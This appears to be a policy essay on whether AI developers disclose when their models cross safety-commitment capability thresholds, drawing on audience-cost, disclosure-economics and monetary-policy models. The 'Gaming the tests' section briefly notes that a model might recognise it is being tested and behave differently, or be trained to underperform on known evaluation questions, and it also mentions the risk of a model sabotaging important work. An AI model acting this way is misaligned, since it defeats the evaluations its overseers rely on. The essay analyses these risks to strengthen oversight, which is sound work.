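Most of what developers publish about a model comes out when they release it. Customers want to know what the new model can do, and a system card, which describes the model and its safety tests, helps tell them. Internal deployment has no similar event to prompt publication. Engineers may use a model to write code or run experiments months before its release, or the company may never sell it.

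OpenAI's commitment to publish results applies to major deployments, so it may not report on a model in internal use. The Astra announcement in August was therefore useful partly because it came before the release. It showed that a developer can disclose an internal model's status within a day of the determination.

Google does its main assessment of a new frontier model before the first external deployment. For misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, it requires its deployment protections only when people outside the company will use the model. Google considers background checks and access restrictions adequate against misuse by its own staff. It is stricter about models that might undermine human control or speed up AI research. For these, an internal review body must also approve "high-risk internal deployments", such as using a model to build the company's security systems.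 Google has not promised the public any way to find out whether the review took place.

Anthropic has the most specific rule. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public. The rule covers the risk that a model relied on for important work might sabotage it, and the risk that AI might automate AI research. The 30 days start from the determination, not from the day staff begin using the model. If engineers started using a model on 1 March and the company made the determination on 1 June, it would have until 1 July to publish, four months after use began.

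The rule also relies on the company's judgement of what counts as "significantly" greater. Anthropic has limited its own discretion in one case, by requiring that the next Risk Report include any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must also discuss whether its decisions to deploy such models between reports still seem reasonable.

This rule does not cover an internal model that is dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology. The omission makes some sense, since outsiders without access to a model cannot ask it for help with a weapon, but they could if they stole the weights.

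Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on unreleased models and refers to one model only as "Model 2". By using a pseudonym, a company can publish its assessment of an unreleased model without revealing what it plans to sell or when.

### Competition

The developers agreed to some limits on transparency before most of them had published a framework. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to be open about how they carried them out, except where this would "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal ...". They also said they should share more detail with trusted actors, including their home governments. Under the exception, each company decides for itself how to weigh its own secrets against the public's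 interest.

Commercial secrecy most clearly justifies hiding parts of the indicator and the reasons. An evaluation report may reveal a model's size, how the company trained it or what it costs to run. Anthropic allows itself to redact such technical details, along with trade secrets and other confidential business information. Rivals could copy a training method, and the public rarely needs to know it to judge whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

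For most thresholds, competition is a poor reason to hide whether a model has crossed them. Once a company has released a model, its rivals can test the model's knowledge of biology themselves, subject to its safeguards, so they would learn little from an announcement that it had crossed the threshold. Research automation is an exception, because a company that announces that AI is greatly accelerating its research tells competitors that it may soon pull ahead. The evidence is also sensitive, because Google may assess its research thresholds partly from information about its own progress, which a rival would want to see.

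A competitor might respond to such an announcement by cutting its safety work to catch up, so secrecy could sometimes reduce risk. But secrecy can also stop other companies' commitments from working. Anthropic promises to delay development, if necessary, when it has or is about to have a model that crosses its research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It admits it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions are met. If every company hides its status from the others, none can be sure it is far enough ahead to slow down safely.

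Commercial pressure can push a company to disclose a lead as well as to hide it, since prospective shareholders would want to know about progress that the company might prefer to keep from its rivals. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced in a November 2026 share-sale filing that it had met its research threshold.

### Information hazards

Some evaluation results are information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm no matter who publishes it. If a biology evaluation includes a correct answer to a question that would-be weapon makers have failed to answer, publishing that answer could cause the harm the evaluation was meant to prevent. A list of the software flaws that a model found in a cyber evaluation would also help attackers until the flaws were fixed.

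Even the scores may be hazardous if they are detailed enough. A malicious user could learn what to ask a model from a table showing that it is poor at planning an attack but excellent at one laboratory step. A single overall score carries much less of this risk. The written reasons carry an intermediate risk, because a company can usually explain why the evidence persuaded it without repeating the dangerous parts.

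This argument is weaker as a reason to hide a yes-or-no status, because the statement "this model meets the threshold" contains no instructions. Criminals may learn from it which model to attack, and Google notes that well-resourced state actors might be interested in models that greatly assist cyberattacks. That risk could justify a short delay while the company improves its security, particularly for an internal model that thieves don't know about. It is a less convincing reason once the model is on sale and its abilities are widely known. OpenAI evidently thought the benefits of disclosure outweighed the risk when it announced Astra's status before releasing the model.

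Some of the company's actions also need partial secrecy. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic described its intended security measures only in general terms, to avoid helping attackers. One was to plant fake copies of model weights that would raise an alarm if anyone touched them. The company could safely publish the idea, which might deter some thieves, but saying which files were fake would defeat the purpose.

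### Legal and contractual limits

Law or contract may also forbid a developer to publish. Anthropic allows redactions for reasons that include export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties. Tests involving nuclear weapons are an obvious case, because much of the knowledge needed to write good questions is classified. If a government laboratory runs such a test, the company may receive only a summary of the result and may not be free to share even that.

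These limits mainly cover the indicator and the parts of the reasons that rely on it. They may also cover the status, but they do not usually cover the rule, which the company wrote itself. A company has no choice when the law forbids disclosure, but a developer that hires an outside laboratory can negotiate the right to publish the overall result before the work begins. A contract is therefore a weaker excuse for withholding that result than a legal ban.

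A company can often disclose that it has left something out even when it cannot disclose what. Anthropic has committed to marking every redaction in its public Risk Reports and to trying to give a brief reason for each. Readers can then tell whether a redaction was made for legal or commercial reasons, though they still have to trust the company to give the correct reason.

### Gaming the tests

Publishing evaluation questions can make a test unreliable, because the questions may end up in the text on which the developer or another company trains its next model. That model might then score well because it has seen the answers, and the company could wrongly conclude that the model has a dangerous capability. This error would be expensive, but it would at least lead to more caution.

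Underestimating a model's capability is the more dangerous error. A company could train a model to do badly on the known questions while it remained able to do the dangerous task. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation the possibility that this awareness is more common than the company believes. If a test's contents help a model to recognise it, that is a good reason to keep them private.

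This reason justifies withholding the questions, the details of the test environment and perhaps the exact score that triggers an alert. It does not justify withholding the overall result or the status, because knowing that a model scored 70 per cent on a secret test does not help anyone cheat on it. Argentina's statistics institute had a similar reason to conceal which shops it sampled, but it could still publish the inflation rate.

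However, secrecy does not stop the developer itself from gaming the test. The company that writes the questions knows them, and so does the team that trains the model, unless the company keeps the questions from that team. The strongest protection against gaming is to have someone outside the company hold the questions, run the test, and show the company only the result.

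## Whether public commitments bind when the public cannot see the trigger

Even when a developer's test results are private, its promise is public, and the developer may keep it if breaking it would be embarrassing enough. Political scientists have debated a similar question since the 1990s, when research on threats between states produced the idea of audience costs.

### Why a costly threat is believable

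A leader with no intention of fighting can still threaten war, so an opponent needs some way to tell a serious threat from a bluff. Fearon modelled a crisis as a "war of attrition" in which each leader chooses from moment to moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which rises as the public confrontation goes on.

An example with invented numbers shows how a penalty at home separates serious leaders from bluffers. Conceding quietly is worth 0 to either leader, and a concession by the opponent is worth 20. War is worth 5 to the serious leader and −60 to the bluffer. A leader who makes a threat and then backs down loses 50 at home. If the opponent gives in to half of all threats, the serious leader can expect 12.5 from making one (half of 20 plus half of 5). The bluffer would back down rather than fight, so he can expect −15 (half of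 20 minus half of 50) and does better to stay quiet. An opponent who hears a threat can therefore infer that the leader is serious. Without the penalty, the bluffer could expect 10 from a threat, so both leaders would make threats and the opponent would learn nothing from hearing one.

The penalty can also change what a leader does later. If the penalty for backing down were 80 instead of 50, even the bluffer would rather fight than retreat after making a threat. In *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, Slantchev (2006) describes this as leaders tying their own hands, and notes the danger that two leaders who both escalate too far will end up in a war. Tying hands is the main purpose of an AI commitment, because the people who write it want the penalty to deter the company's future managers from retreating.

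### The arithmetic of a hidden trigger

An audience can punish a broken commitment only if it has heard the commitment, learns that the trigger was met, notices that the developer has not taken the promised action, and has some means of punishing the developer. The first three conditions determine the chance of detection, p, and the last determines the size of the penalty, A, so the expected penalty is p × A. If breaking the commitment saves the developer B, a developer that cares only about money will break it whenever p × A is less than B.

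Suppose a developer would lose $40 million by delaying a model to keep a promise, and $100 million in business if it were caught breaking the promise. Breaking it then pays if the chance of being caught is below 40 per cent. The table compares a visible trigger with a hidden one, assuming everyone has heard the promise. All the figures are invented.

| | Visible trigger | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
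| Chance that the audience learns the trigger was met | 95% | 10% |
| Chance that it then notices the missing action | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of detection | 85.5% | 9% |
| Expected cost of breaking the promise | $85.5 million | $9 million |
| Saving from breaking the promise | $40 million | $40 million |

The developer keeps its promise when the trigger is visible and breaks it when the trigger is hidden, even though the promise, the penalty and the visibility of the action are the same in both cases. It would keep its promise in the hidden case only if the audience had at least a 44 per cent chance (40 ÷ 90) of learning that the trigger was met.

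A harsher penalty could in principle make up for poor detection, though at a 9 per cent chance of detection it would have to exceed about $444 million. It would also make concealment more valuable. Cutting the chance of detection from 9 to 4 per cent saves the developer $5 million in expected penalties when the penalty is $100 million, and $22.5 million when it is $450 million. A developer that runs its own tests and judges the results itself has many ways to cut that chance, such as testing less thoroughly or writing less down.

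Punishing on suspicion doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the public blames a developer 50% of the time when it has broken its promise and 20% of the time when it has kept it. Breaking the promise then raises the chance of a penalty by 30 percentage points. That costs the developer an expected $30 million, which is less than the $40 million it saves by breaking the promise.

Many managers would keep a promise they could safely break. The arithmetic applies to those who wouldn't, or who would talk themselves into believing the trigger had not been met.

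### Do audiences really punish?

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tested for the penalty directly with survey experiments. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out, and in another the president threatened to push out the invaders and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded either way, so any difference in the answers came from the empty threat. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat, and the penalty grew with the level of escalation. Respondents who disapproved tended to mention the president's inconsistency, lost credibility or incompetence.

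Tomz's respondents learned about the threat and the retreat within a few sentences, so the chance of detection was 100 per cent. The experiment is good evidence that people dislike a broken threat once they know about it, but it does not measure how often they would find out. Trager (2024), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, also points out that Tomz did not compare the penalty with the losses from going to war. In the terms used above, Tomz showed that A is greater than zero, but not that it is greater than B.

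Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any in which audience costs mattered much. Leaders usually avoid clear threats because they want to keep their options open. They warn of unspecified "grave consequences", or promise to respond at a time and place of their choosing, which makes it hard to say later that they broke their word. Snyder and Borghard also found that the public cares more about a policy's success than about the leader's consistency. They found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the Suez crisis of 1956, which they consider the clearest example of an ultimatum, the government that made the threat backed down and the public did not punish it.

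Defenders of the theory reply that the evidence should be scarce, because leaders avoid making empty threats when they expect to be punished heavily for them. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory difficult to test. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out their threats, and that historians can look at what happened to those leaders.

Leaders can also escape blame by saying that circumstances have changed. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there after all. Snyder and Borghard cite survey experiments by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, in which audience costs "shrink dramatically" if the president can point to new information. An AI developer can often point to new information, because its tests and its understanding of the risks change every few months.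 If the developer keeps the evidence secret, readers can't tell whether the new information justified the change.

The preference for good outcomes is a more serious problem for AI commitments. Customers who like a new model may not care that the developer released it without a protection it had promised, at least until something goes wrong. But Ashworth and Ramsay (2022), in *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, argue that penalties should be based on what citizens want to happen and need not match how they feel about each action. A customer who is glad to have the model early could still sensibly punish the developer so that it keeps its next promise, which may matter more.

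All of this work applies to if-then commitments only by analogy. Audience cost theory mostly concerns threats that leaders make during a crisis, and Snyder and Borghard deliberately leave promises aside. An if-then commitment is a promise, often made years before anyone needs it. Other scholars have extended the theory to debt repayment, trade agreements and monetary policy, which are closer to the AI case.

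### What the audience can find out

Fearon assumed that citizens would punish a leader caught bluffing, and Slantchev asks why they would. Citizens have no reason to punish a retreat by a leader who wants exactly what they want, because they would have retreated too. They have a reason only if the retreat shows them something bad about the leader, such as incompetence or different aims. Slantchev assumes that citizens forgive honest mistakes and want to punish deliberate misconduct, so they need enough information to tell the two apart.

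In Slantchev's model, citizens can learn from politicians, who choose their words for political advantage, or from the media, which may be inaccurate and biased. If citizens hear only from politicians, audience costs do not arise in democracies or autocracies, though they can arise in some regimes between the two under fairly restrictive conditions. A free press allows voters in a democracy to impose these costs, even if its reports are unreliable, as long as politicians cannot easily manipulate it.

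Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, also argue that the theory implicitly requires a free press. *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places* adds that opposition parties help by exposing a leader's blunders, but only where the public has access to the mass media. That study found that leaders in countries with both fared better when they made threats.

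On this account, an AI company's statement that its model is below a threshold is like a politician's speech, and so is a rival's accusation that the model has crossed it. An outside source with incomplete information may be more useful than a detailed company statement, as long as the company can't control the source. Cavallo's price index for Argentina covered only supermarket goods, but it discredited the official figures because the government didn't control it.

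*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) offers some support for secrecy. In its model, both the state making a threat and the state receiving it have a domestic audience. A private threat is less credible than a public one, but the recipient can yield to it without being embarrassed in front of its own public. Kurizaki shows that private threats can be as effective as public ones, and uses a dispute over the Alaska boundary as an example.

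A regulator might use this logic with an AI developer. If an official privately warns a company that a model is too dangerous to release, the company can postpone the launch and give customers some other reason. If the warning is public, the company might fight it to avoid looking reckless to its investors. In Kurizaki's model, however, one party must threaten another. The model supports confidential enforcement by an authority that knows the trigger has been met, but it gives no reason to expect a company to restrain itself when nobody else knows.

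### Customers, investors and governments

Customers can punish a developer by taking their business elsewhere, but they rarely see the evidence that should have decided which protections its product needed. They also benefit directly from a faster release.

Investors may learn more than the public, especially from the documents a company must give them before selling shares. Anthropic's November 2026 filing, for instance, included its research threshold determination. But investors lose money when a company delays a model, so their pressure can work against the commitment. They are more likely to support the commitment if they expect a breach to end in lawsuits or heavy regulation.

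Governments can impose the largest penalties, and companies may show them evidence withheld from the public. A government's ability to act depends on whether the law requires the promised action and whether officials have the time and expertise to understand the evidence. A minister may also want the national industry to move quickly, just as fisheries ministers wanted larger quotas for their own ports.

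### A promise withdrawn in public

Anthropic openly changed a commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It acknowledged that the previous policy had committed it to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The new version separated what the company planned to do by itself from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone.

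Anthropic argued that the risk to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while the others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. This was a version of the appeal to changed circumstances, except that Anthropic was mostly describing changes it expected.

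The change quickly drew criticism. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) said that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He endorsed TIME magazine's description of Anthropic as dropping its "flagship safety pledge". He argued that the old safety levels mattered to outsiders because the company would have to do what it had agreed to, even if this proved expensive, or at least admit that it hadn't. The new policy called for a "strong argument" that a model was safe and left Anthropic to decide whether its own argument was strong enough. He told readers to treat the policy as a plan of action instead of a set of commitments.

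Mowshowitz also reported Karnofsky's argument for the new policy. Karnofsky thought it preserved the main goals of the old one, which were to push the company to improve its protections, to try out practices, and to build agreement about the risks. He also saw it as an advantage that a bad Risk Report would not automatically block a release, and Mowshowitz agreed that this would make the reports more honest and complete.

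Anthropic had retained some conditional promises. If its competitors had strong safety measures for highly capable models, Anthropic would at least match them, delaying development if necessary until it did. Mowshowitz objected that the policy did not cover the situation he considered most likely, in which Anthropic has no significant lead and faces a strong competitor with weaker protections.

Anthropic visibly lost trust among people who follow AI safety closely and drew some unflattering headlines, but this was not enough to make it restore the promise. In April, Anthropic clarified that it might consider a pause even outside the situations listed in the policy, and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. It did not mention the critics in its notes on these changes. In Version 3.4, published in July, Anthropic still declined to commit to the industry-wide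 standards on its own.

The critics could object only because Anthropic had published both versions and explained the difference. Suppose another developer leaves its promise in place but, when a model approaches the threshold, chooses easier tests and concludes that the threshold has not been met. The published policy would look as strict as before, and journalists would have no change to report. Anthropic left basic techniques out of some of its early evaluations, and outsiders know this only because the company told them.

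This gives developers a bad incentive. Openly weakening a promise might cost a company $20 million in lost trust, while quietly misapplying it has an expected cost of only $9 million with the hidden trigger in the table. A company that cares only about its reputation would choose the quiet option, although the open change is more honest and gives everyone a chance to respond. Critics should still object to changes they think are wrong, but their objections will lead some companies to misapply promises quietly instead, unless someone can also check how companies apply the promises they leave in place.

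### Employees as an audience

A developer's staff see far more than outsiders. They may know that an internal model exists, how it performed in tests and which protections are missing. They can object in meetings, refuse to do the work or resign, and a company that competes for scarce researchers has reason to care about their opinion.

Anthropic relies on this audience in its policy. Before July 2026, it promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. It now promises the full text to at least 200 employees and a "minimally-redacted" version to the other cleared staff. Anthropic explained that some information may be important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share that widely, especially as the company grows. This reason is sensible, but the evidence that most needs checking may often be the most sensitive, so the change could leave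 fewer employees able to check it.

If each of the 200 readers had an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing a breach, the chance that at least one would do so would be 87 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), high enough to deter the developer in the example. But a biologist may not recognise a weak cybersecurity test, and many recipients may never read the whole report. If only 20 people understood the problem, the chance would fall to 18 per cent. The true figure could be lower still, because colleagues don't decide independently whether to expose a breach. They hear the same explanations from the same managers, and may own shares that would lose value in a scandal. Anthropic's policy also does not specify how the company chooses the 200 readers.

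Staff who suspect a breach can report it inside the company, anonymously if they wish. They can choose among several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter, including on reports it found unsubstantiated. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly.

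After that, Anthropic "may" tell the public. An internal report could therefore work as intended, with the breach confirmed and fully corrected, without outsiders ever hearing about it. This may be enough to fix a particular fault, especially if the directors are willing to overrule the chief executive. But it creates no audience cost outside the company if outsiders never learn that the company broke its promise.

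An employee who is dissatisfied with the response can raise the concern publicly. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise the company, in a way that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. However, this promise does not give them permission to publish the redacted parts of a Risk Report. Whistleblower laws may protect some employees, depending on what they disclose and to whom.

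Leaks to journalists are a poor substitute for a regular channel. They tend to concern events that many people know about, like the cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, and they often come late. A secret with a 10 per cent chance of leaking each year has a 41 per cent chance of leaking within five years, slightly above the 40 per cent needed to deter the developer in the example. But by then the company will have benefited from the breach for years, and the managers responsible may have left. A leak may also include only the evidence the source saw. If an employee says that a model crossed a threshold and the company denies it, readers who cannot see the test results must decide whom to believe.

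## What outsiders can infer from silence, actions and their own tests

Outsiders who cannot see a developer's test results still have some evidence about whether its models have reached a capability trigger. They can note what the developer has declined to publish, watch which protections it adopts, and test the models it releases.

### Why silence can be bad news

Buyers can sometimes work out the truth from what a seller leaves unsaid. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing, or something vague, but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed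 seven and charged more. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague.

The same reasoning can be applied to AI developers. Suppose each developer knows its model's safety margin, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (most dangerous) to 1 (safest). Outsiders assume that a silent developer has the average margin of all the silent ones. If only developers above 0.8 publish, the silent ones average 0.4, so a developer at 0.6 publishes too because silence makes its model look less safe than it is. Once everyone above 0.4 has published, the average among the rest falls to 0.2, and those between 0.2 and 0.4 have a reason to publish. This continues until only the developers with the lowest margins are silent.

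Economists call this process unravelling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misstate them. If AI developers were in that position, they would publish everything out of self-interest, and a law against false statements would be the only one needed.

However, both models assume that a statement is true and that anyone can check it easily. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. A developer's claim that its model would not "significantly help" a novice build a weapon is closer to the doctor's claim. Milgrom also assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. He mentions the case where the buyer can't, but does not work it out.

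### When disclosure is costly

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that a fixed cost of disclosure stops the unravelling before it is complete. The cost might be the price of an audit, or the damage from telling competitors something useful. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the condition for the lowest value, T, at which a firm discloses:

T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

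The left side is what a firm at T gets by disclosing, after paying the cost c. The right side is the average value of all firms at or below T, which is what outsiders assume about a silent firm. A firm at T does equally well by disclosing or staying silent.

If safety margins are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average margin below T is T ÷ 2. The condition becomes T − c = T ÷ 2, so T = 2c, and developers disclose only if their margin is above 2c. The table adds an invented trigger, which a model meets if its margin is below 0.05. Before any developer discloses, the chance that a given model has met the trigger is 5 per cent.

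| Disclosure cost (c) | Who stays silent | Average margin of the silent | Chance that a silent developer has met the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only those at the very bottom | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | The worst fifth | 0.1 | 25% |
| 0.25 | The worst half | 0.25 | 10% |
| 0.4 | The worst four-fifths | 0.4 | 6% |
| 0.5 or more | Everyone | 0.5 | 5% |

When the cost of speaking is 0.1, silence should make outsiders five times as suspicious that a developer has met the trigger, although three-quarters of silent developers have not. When the cost is 0.5 or more, no developer speaks, so outsiders learn nothing from silence.

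Outsiders rarely know how much harm a disclosure would do, and a developer with something to hide will exaggerate it. But outsiders can compare the likely harm from different disclosures. Detailed biology scores may be hazardous or commercially sensitive, while a yes-or-no status usually is not. A developer that won't give its status therefore warrants more suspicion than one that gives its status but withholds the scores.

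*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises Verrecchia's later result that firms with more precise information disclose more of it, because withholding it hurts them more. Capability evaluations are often imprecise, so by this result AI developers would stay silent more often than companies with, say, audited sales figures.

Smith also points out that a firm facing these costs would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. In the example, outsiders' average estimate across all developers is 0.5 whether or not anyone speaks. At a cost of 0.1, four-fifths of developers pay to disclose, which costs 0.08 per developer on average. Developers as a group would therefore save money by agreeing to stay silent, even though each safe developer wants to speak once it knows its own result. The public might still want the information, which is an argument for making disclosure compulsory.

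### When there may be nothing to disclose

In 1985, Ronald Dye, another accounting scholar, found a different way that unravelling can fail. In his model, some managers have no information to disclose and cannot prove that they have none, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

If p is the chance that a developer has no result, and margins are evenly spread as before, the disclosure threshold is √p ÷ (1 + √p). Suppose 25 developers out of 100 have no result, so p is 0.25 and the threshold is one-third. Of the 75 with a result, the 50 above one-third publish it and the other 25 keep quiet. That makes 50 silent developers, half of whom are hiding a poor result. The average margin across all 50 is one-third, which is bad but much better than the zero that outsiders would assume if everyone had a result.

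Smith suggests that costs are the more likely explanation for silence when a firm clearly has the information, and that Dye's model fits better when outsiders cannot tell whether it does. By that test, Verrecchia's cost-based model suits a released AI model whose developer has announced that it ran evaluations, while Dye's suits an internal AI model that the developer may not have tested yet. Outsiders who don't know that an internal model exists also don't know that its developer is being silent about it.

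In Dye's model, who has a result is random, but a developer chooses whether and when to test, and may prefer not to know if it expects bad news. A published testing schedule largely removes the excuse of having no result to report. Anthropic has promised a Risk Report every three to six months, so if seven months pass without one, readers can reasonably ask why.

A developer can also publish some results and leave out others. Milgrom considers a buyer who has time to take in only some of the facts about a product, and finds that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer can correct for this by assuming that no missing fact is better than the worst one reported. Suppose a developer runs 20 evaluations and publishes five, the least reassuring of which shows a margin of 0.6. Readers should assume that the other 15 show margins of 0.6 or lower. They can do so only if they know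 there were 20, so a developer should publish the number of evaluations it ran even if it withholds some results.

### Bad safety news and good business news

All these models assume that everyone agrees on which news is bad. A developer's announcement that its model has crossed a capability threshold may alarm regulators but impress investors.

To add this second audience to the safety example, suppose the developer gains k from investors for each unit by which its margin falls, and loses 1 from everyone else. With a disclosure cost of 0.1 and k at zero, developers disclose above 0.2, as before. If k is 0.5, being thought safe is worth half as much, and the threshold rises to 0.4. If k is 0.8, the threshold reaches 1 and no developer discloses. If k is 1.5, the investors' reaction outweighs everyone else's, so developers with margins below 0.6 disclose and the safest 40 per cent stay silent.

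To interpret silence, an outsider needs to know whom the developer most wants to please. A company about to sell shares may be eager to announce that it has crossed a threshold for automating research, while a company worried about new legislation may prefer to keep quiet about the same result. A company's statement that it has met a threshold is also less credible when it helps to sell a product than when it obliges the company to delay one.

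Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news may provoke someone else to harm the firm, for example by entering its market. In some cases the firm discloses only moderate values. An AI developer could do the same if its weakest results would disappoint investors and its strongest would prompt regulators to step in. Outsiders would then see unremarkable results and have to guess whether the withheld ones were weak or strong.

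### Policymakers with private information

Economists have studied a similar problem in central banks, which may know things about the economy that the public does not. Canzoneri (1985), in *Monetary policy games and the role of private information*, considers a bank that is tempted to create surprise inflation to raise output temporarily. The bank also has a good reason to change the money supply, because the public's demand for money shifts and the bank has a private forecast of the shift. If inflation is then high, the public can't tell whether the bank acted on an honest forecast that proved wrong or used the forecast as an excuse.

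This applies to AI even when a model's capabilities eventually become known. Suppose a developer declares a trigger "not met" in March, and by September it is clear that the model has the capability. The developer can say it made the declaration in good faith because its tests in March indicated otherwise. To judge that claim, outsiders need the evidence the developer had in March, which a later test of the model cannot supply.

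If nobody can verify the private information, society might do better with a rule that ignores it. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, asked how much freedom a central bank should have in that case. They expected a trade-off between preventing the bank from abusing its information and letting the bank use it. Their answer was a cap on inflation. The bank may choose any rate up to the cap without explaining its choice, but may never exceed it.

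In their main example, the loss to society in each period is

½[(U + x − μ)² + (μ − αθ)²]

Here x is the inflation people expect when they set wages, and μ is the inflation the bank chooses. The first bracket is unemployment, which falls when inflation exceeds expectations, and U is its normal level. The second bracket measures how far inflation is from αθ, the preferred rate given the bank's private information θ. A larger U makes surprise inflation more tempting, and a larger α makes the private information more important.

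In an example with invented figures, U = 3, α = 8 and θ is spread evenly between −1 and 1. If the public could see θ and hold the bank to the best policy, inflation would range from −4 to 4 per cent and average zero. A bank with full discretion sets inflation 3 points higher at every value of θ. People come to expect this, so average inflation is 3 per cent but average unemployment does not fall. Fixing inflation at zero removes the bank's temptation to inflate but also stops it from responding to θ. The best cap is 2 per cent, which constrains the bank half the time. The average loss is 12.0 with the cap, 14.3 with full discretion and 15.2 with inflation fixed at zero, compared with 9.8 if θ were public.

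The best cap leaves the bank less freedom as U grows relative to α. In this example, the bank should have none once U reaches 8.

Athey and colleagues make several assumptions that matter for AI. They assume that society can impose the rule and see whether the bank obeys it, and that the bank wants what society wants, apart from the temptation to surprise people. They also assume that the bank's private information in each period is unrelated to what it knew before, and that the probabilities follow a fairly regular pattern. They leave out unforeseeable events, but suggest that a real rule might need escape clauses for them.

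A cap works because the bank is tempted in only one direction. An AI developer is usually tempted to declare that a model lacks a dangerous capability, so the equivalent would be a minimum level of protection that depends on something outsiders can observe. For example, every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power might need strong safeguards. The developer could add protections based on private evidence, such as its own tests, but could not use that evidence to go below the minimum.

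This would sometimes be wasteful, because a model may use a lot of computing power and still be harmless. It could also miss a small model with a dangerous skill. Private evidence about capabilities is probably very valuable, which favours discretion, but the commercial temptation is also strong, so the theory doesn't determine how strict the minimum should be. Two of the assumptions also fit AI poorly. Capabilities persist from month to month, so a developer's past determinations are useful evidence about its current ones. A developer that writes its own rule can also change it, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

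### Inferring trigger status from safeguards

The public can learn about a policymaker's private information from what the policymaker does. In *What Kind of Transparency?*, a central bank knows about a shock that the public cannot see directly. The bank's policy responds to the shock, and the public sees that policy before forming its expectations, so the policy also acts as a signal about the shock.

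New safeguards on an AI model can be the same kind of signal. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an outsider puts the chance that a model has a dangerous capability at 30 per cent. The developer adds a safeguard to 80 per cent of models with the capability and to 10 per cent of those without it. Out of 100 models, 24 have both the capability and the safeguard, and 7 have only the safeguard. An outsider who sees the safeguard should therefore raise the estimate to 77 per cent (24 out of 31). If the developer is more cautious and adds the safeguard to 60 per cent of models without the capability, the estimate rises only to 36 per cent (24 out of 66).

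Outsiders therefore learn less from safeguards when a cautious developer adds them because it "cannot rule out" a capability, the wording OpenAI used for Astra. This caution is still worthwhile because the models are better protected, and the developer can make up for the lost information by announcing the status directly.

Outsiders can infer more from some safeguards than from others. A filter that blocks many ordinary biology questions annoys paying customers, so a developer has little reason to install one unless it is worried about biological risks. A general promise of closer monitoring is much less informative, because it is easy to make and could concern almost any risk. A restricted release is also hard to interpret, because the developer may be worried about misuse, short of computing power, or hoping to charge a few large customers a high price.

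Developers know that people draw these conclusions, so a company that wants to keep a model's status secret may delay a safeguard that would reveal it. Closer scrutiny by outsiders could then make the model less safe, at least for a while. A rule requiring the safeguard by a fixed date would reduce this risk, because outsiders could then infer little from when it appeared.

### Testing released models

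Once a developer has released a model, outsiders can test it without relying on the developer's measurements, as Cavallo did with Argentina's prices. If they get the model to do something the developer said it could not do, they have shown the claim is wrong.

A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because the testers may have lacked skill or time, or safeguards may have blocked a capability that the underlying model has. Suppose 10 per cent of a developer's "not met" claims are wrong, and outside testers catch 60 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 claims, 94 would survive testing, and 4 of those, or about 4 per cent, would still be wrong. That is less than half the original error rate, but too high for someone who would accept only 1 per cent of catastrophic-risk claims being wrong.

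Testers can measure a model's capabilities more accurately when they have its weights, because they can remove safeguards and train the model on the task. Customers with ordinary access may be testing a deliberately limited version. For instance, when OpenAI reserved Astra's full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, everyone else was unable to measure those capabilities directly. The restriction may well have been right, but it made the most important capability harder to check independently.

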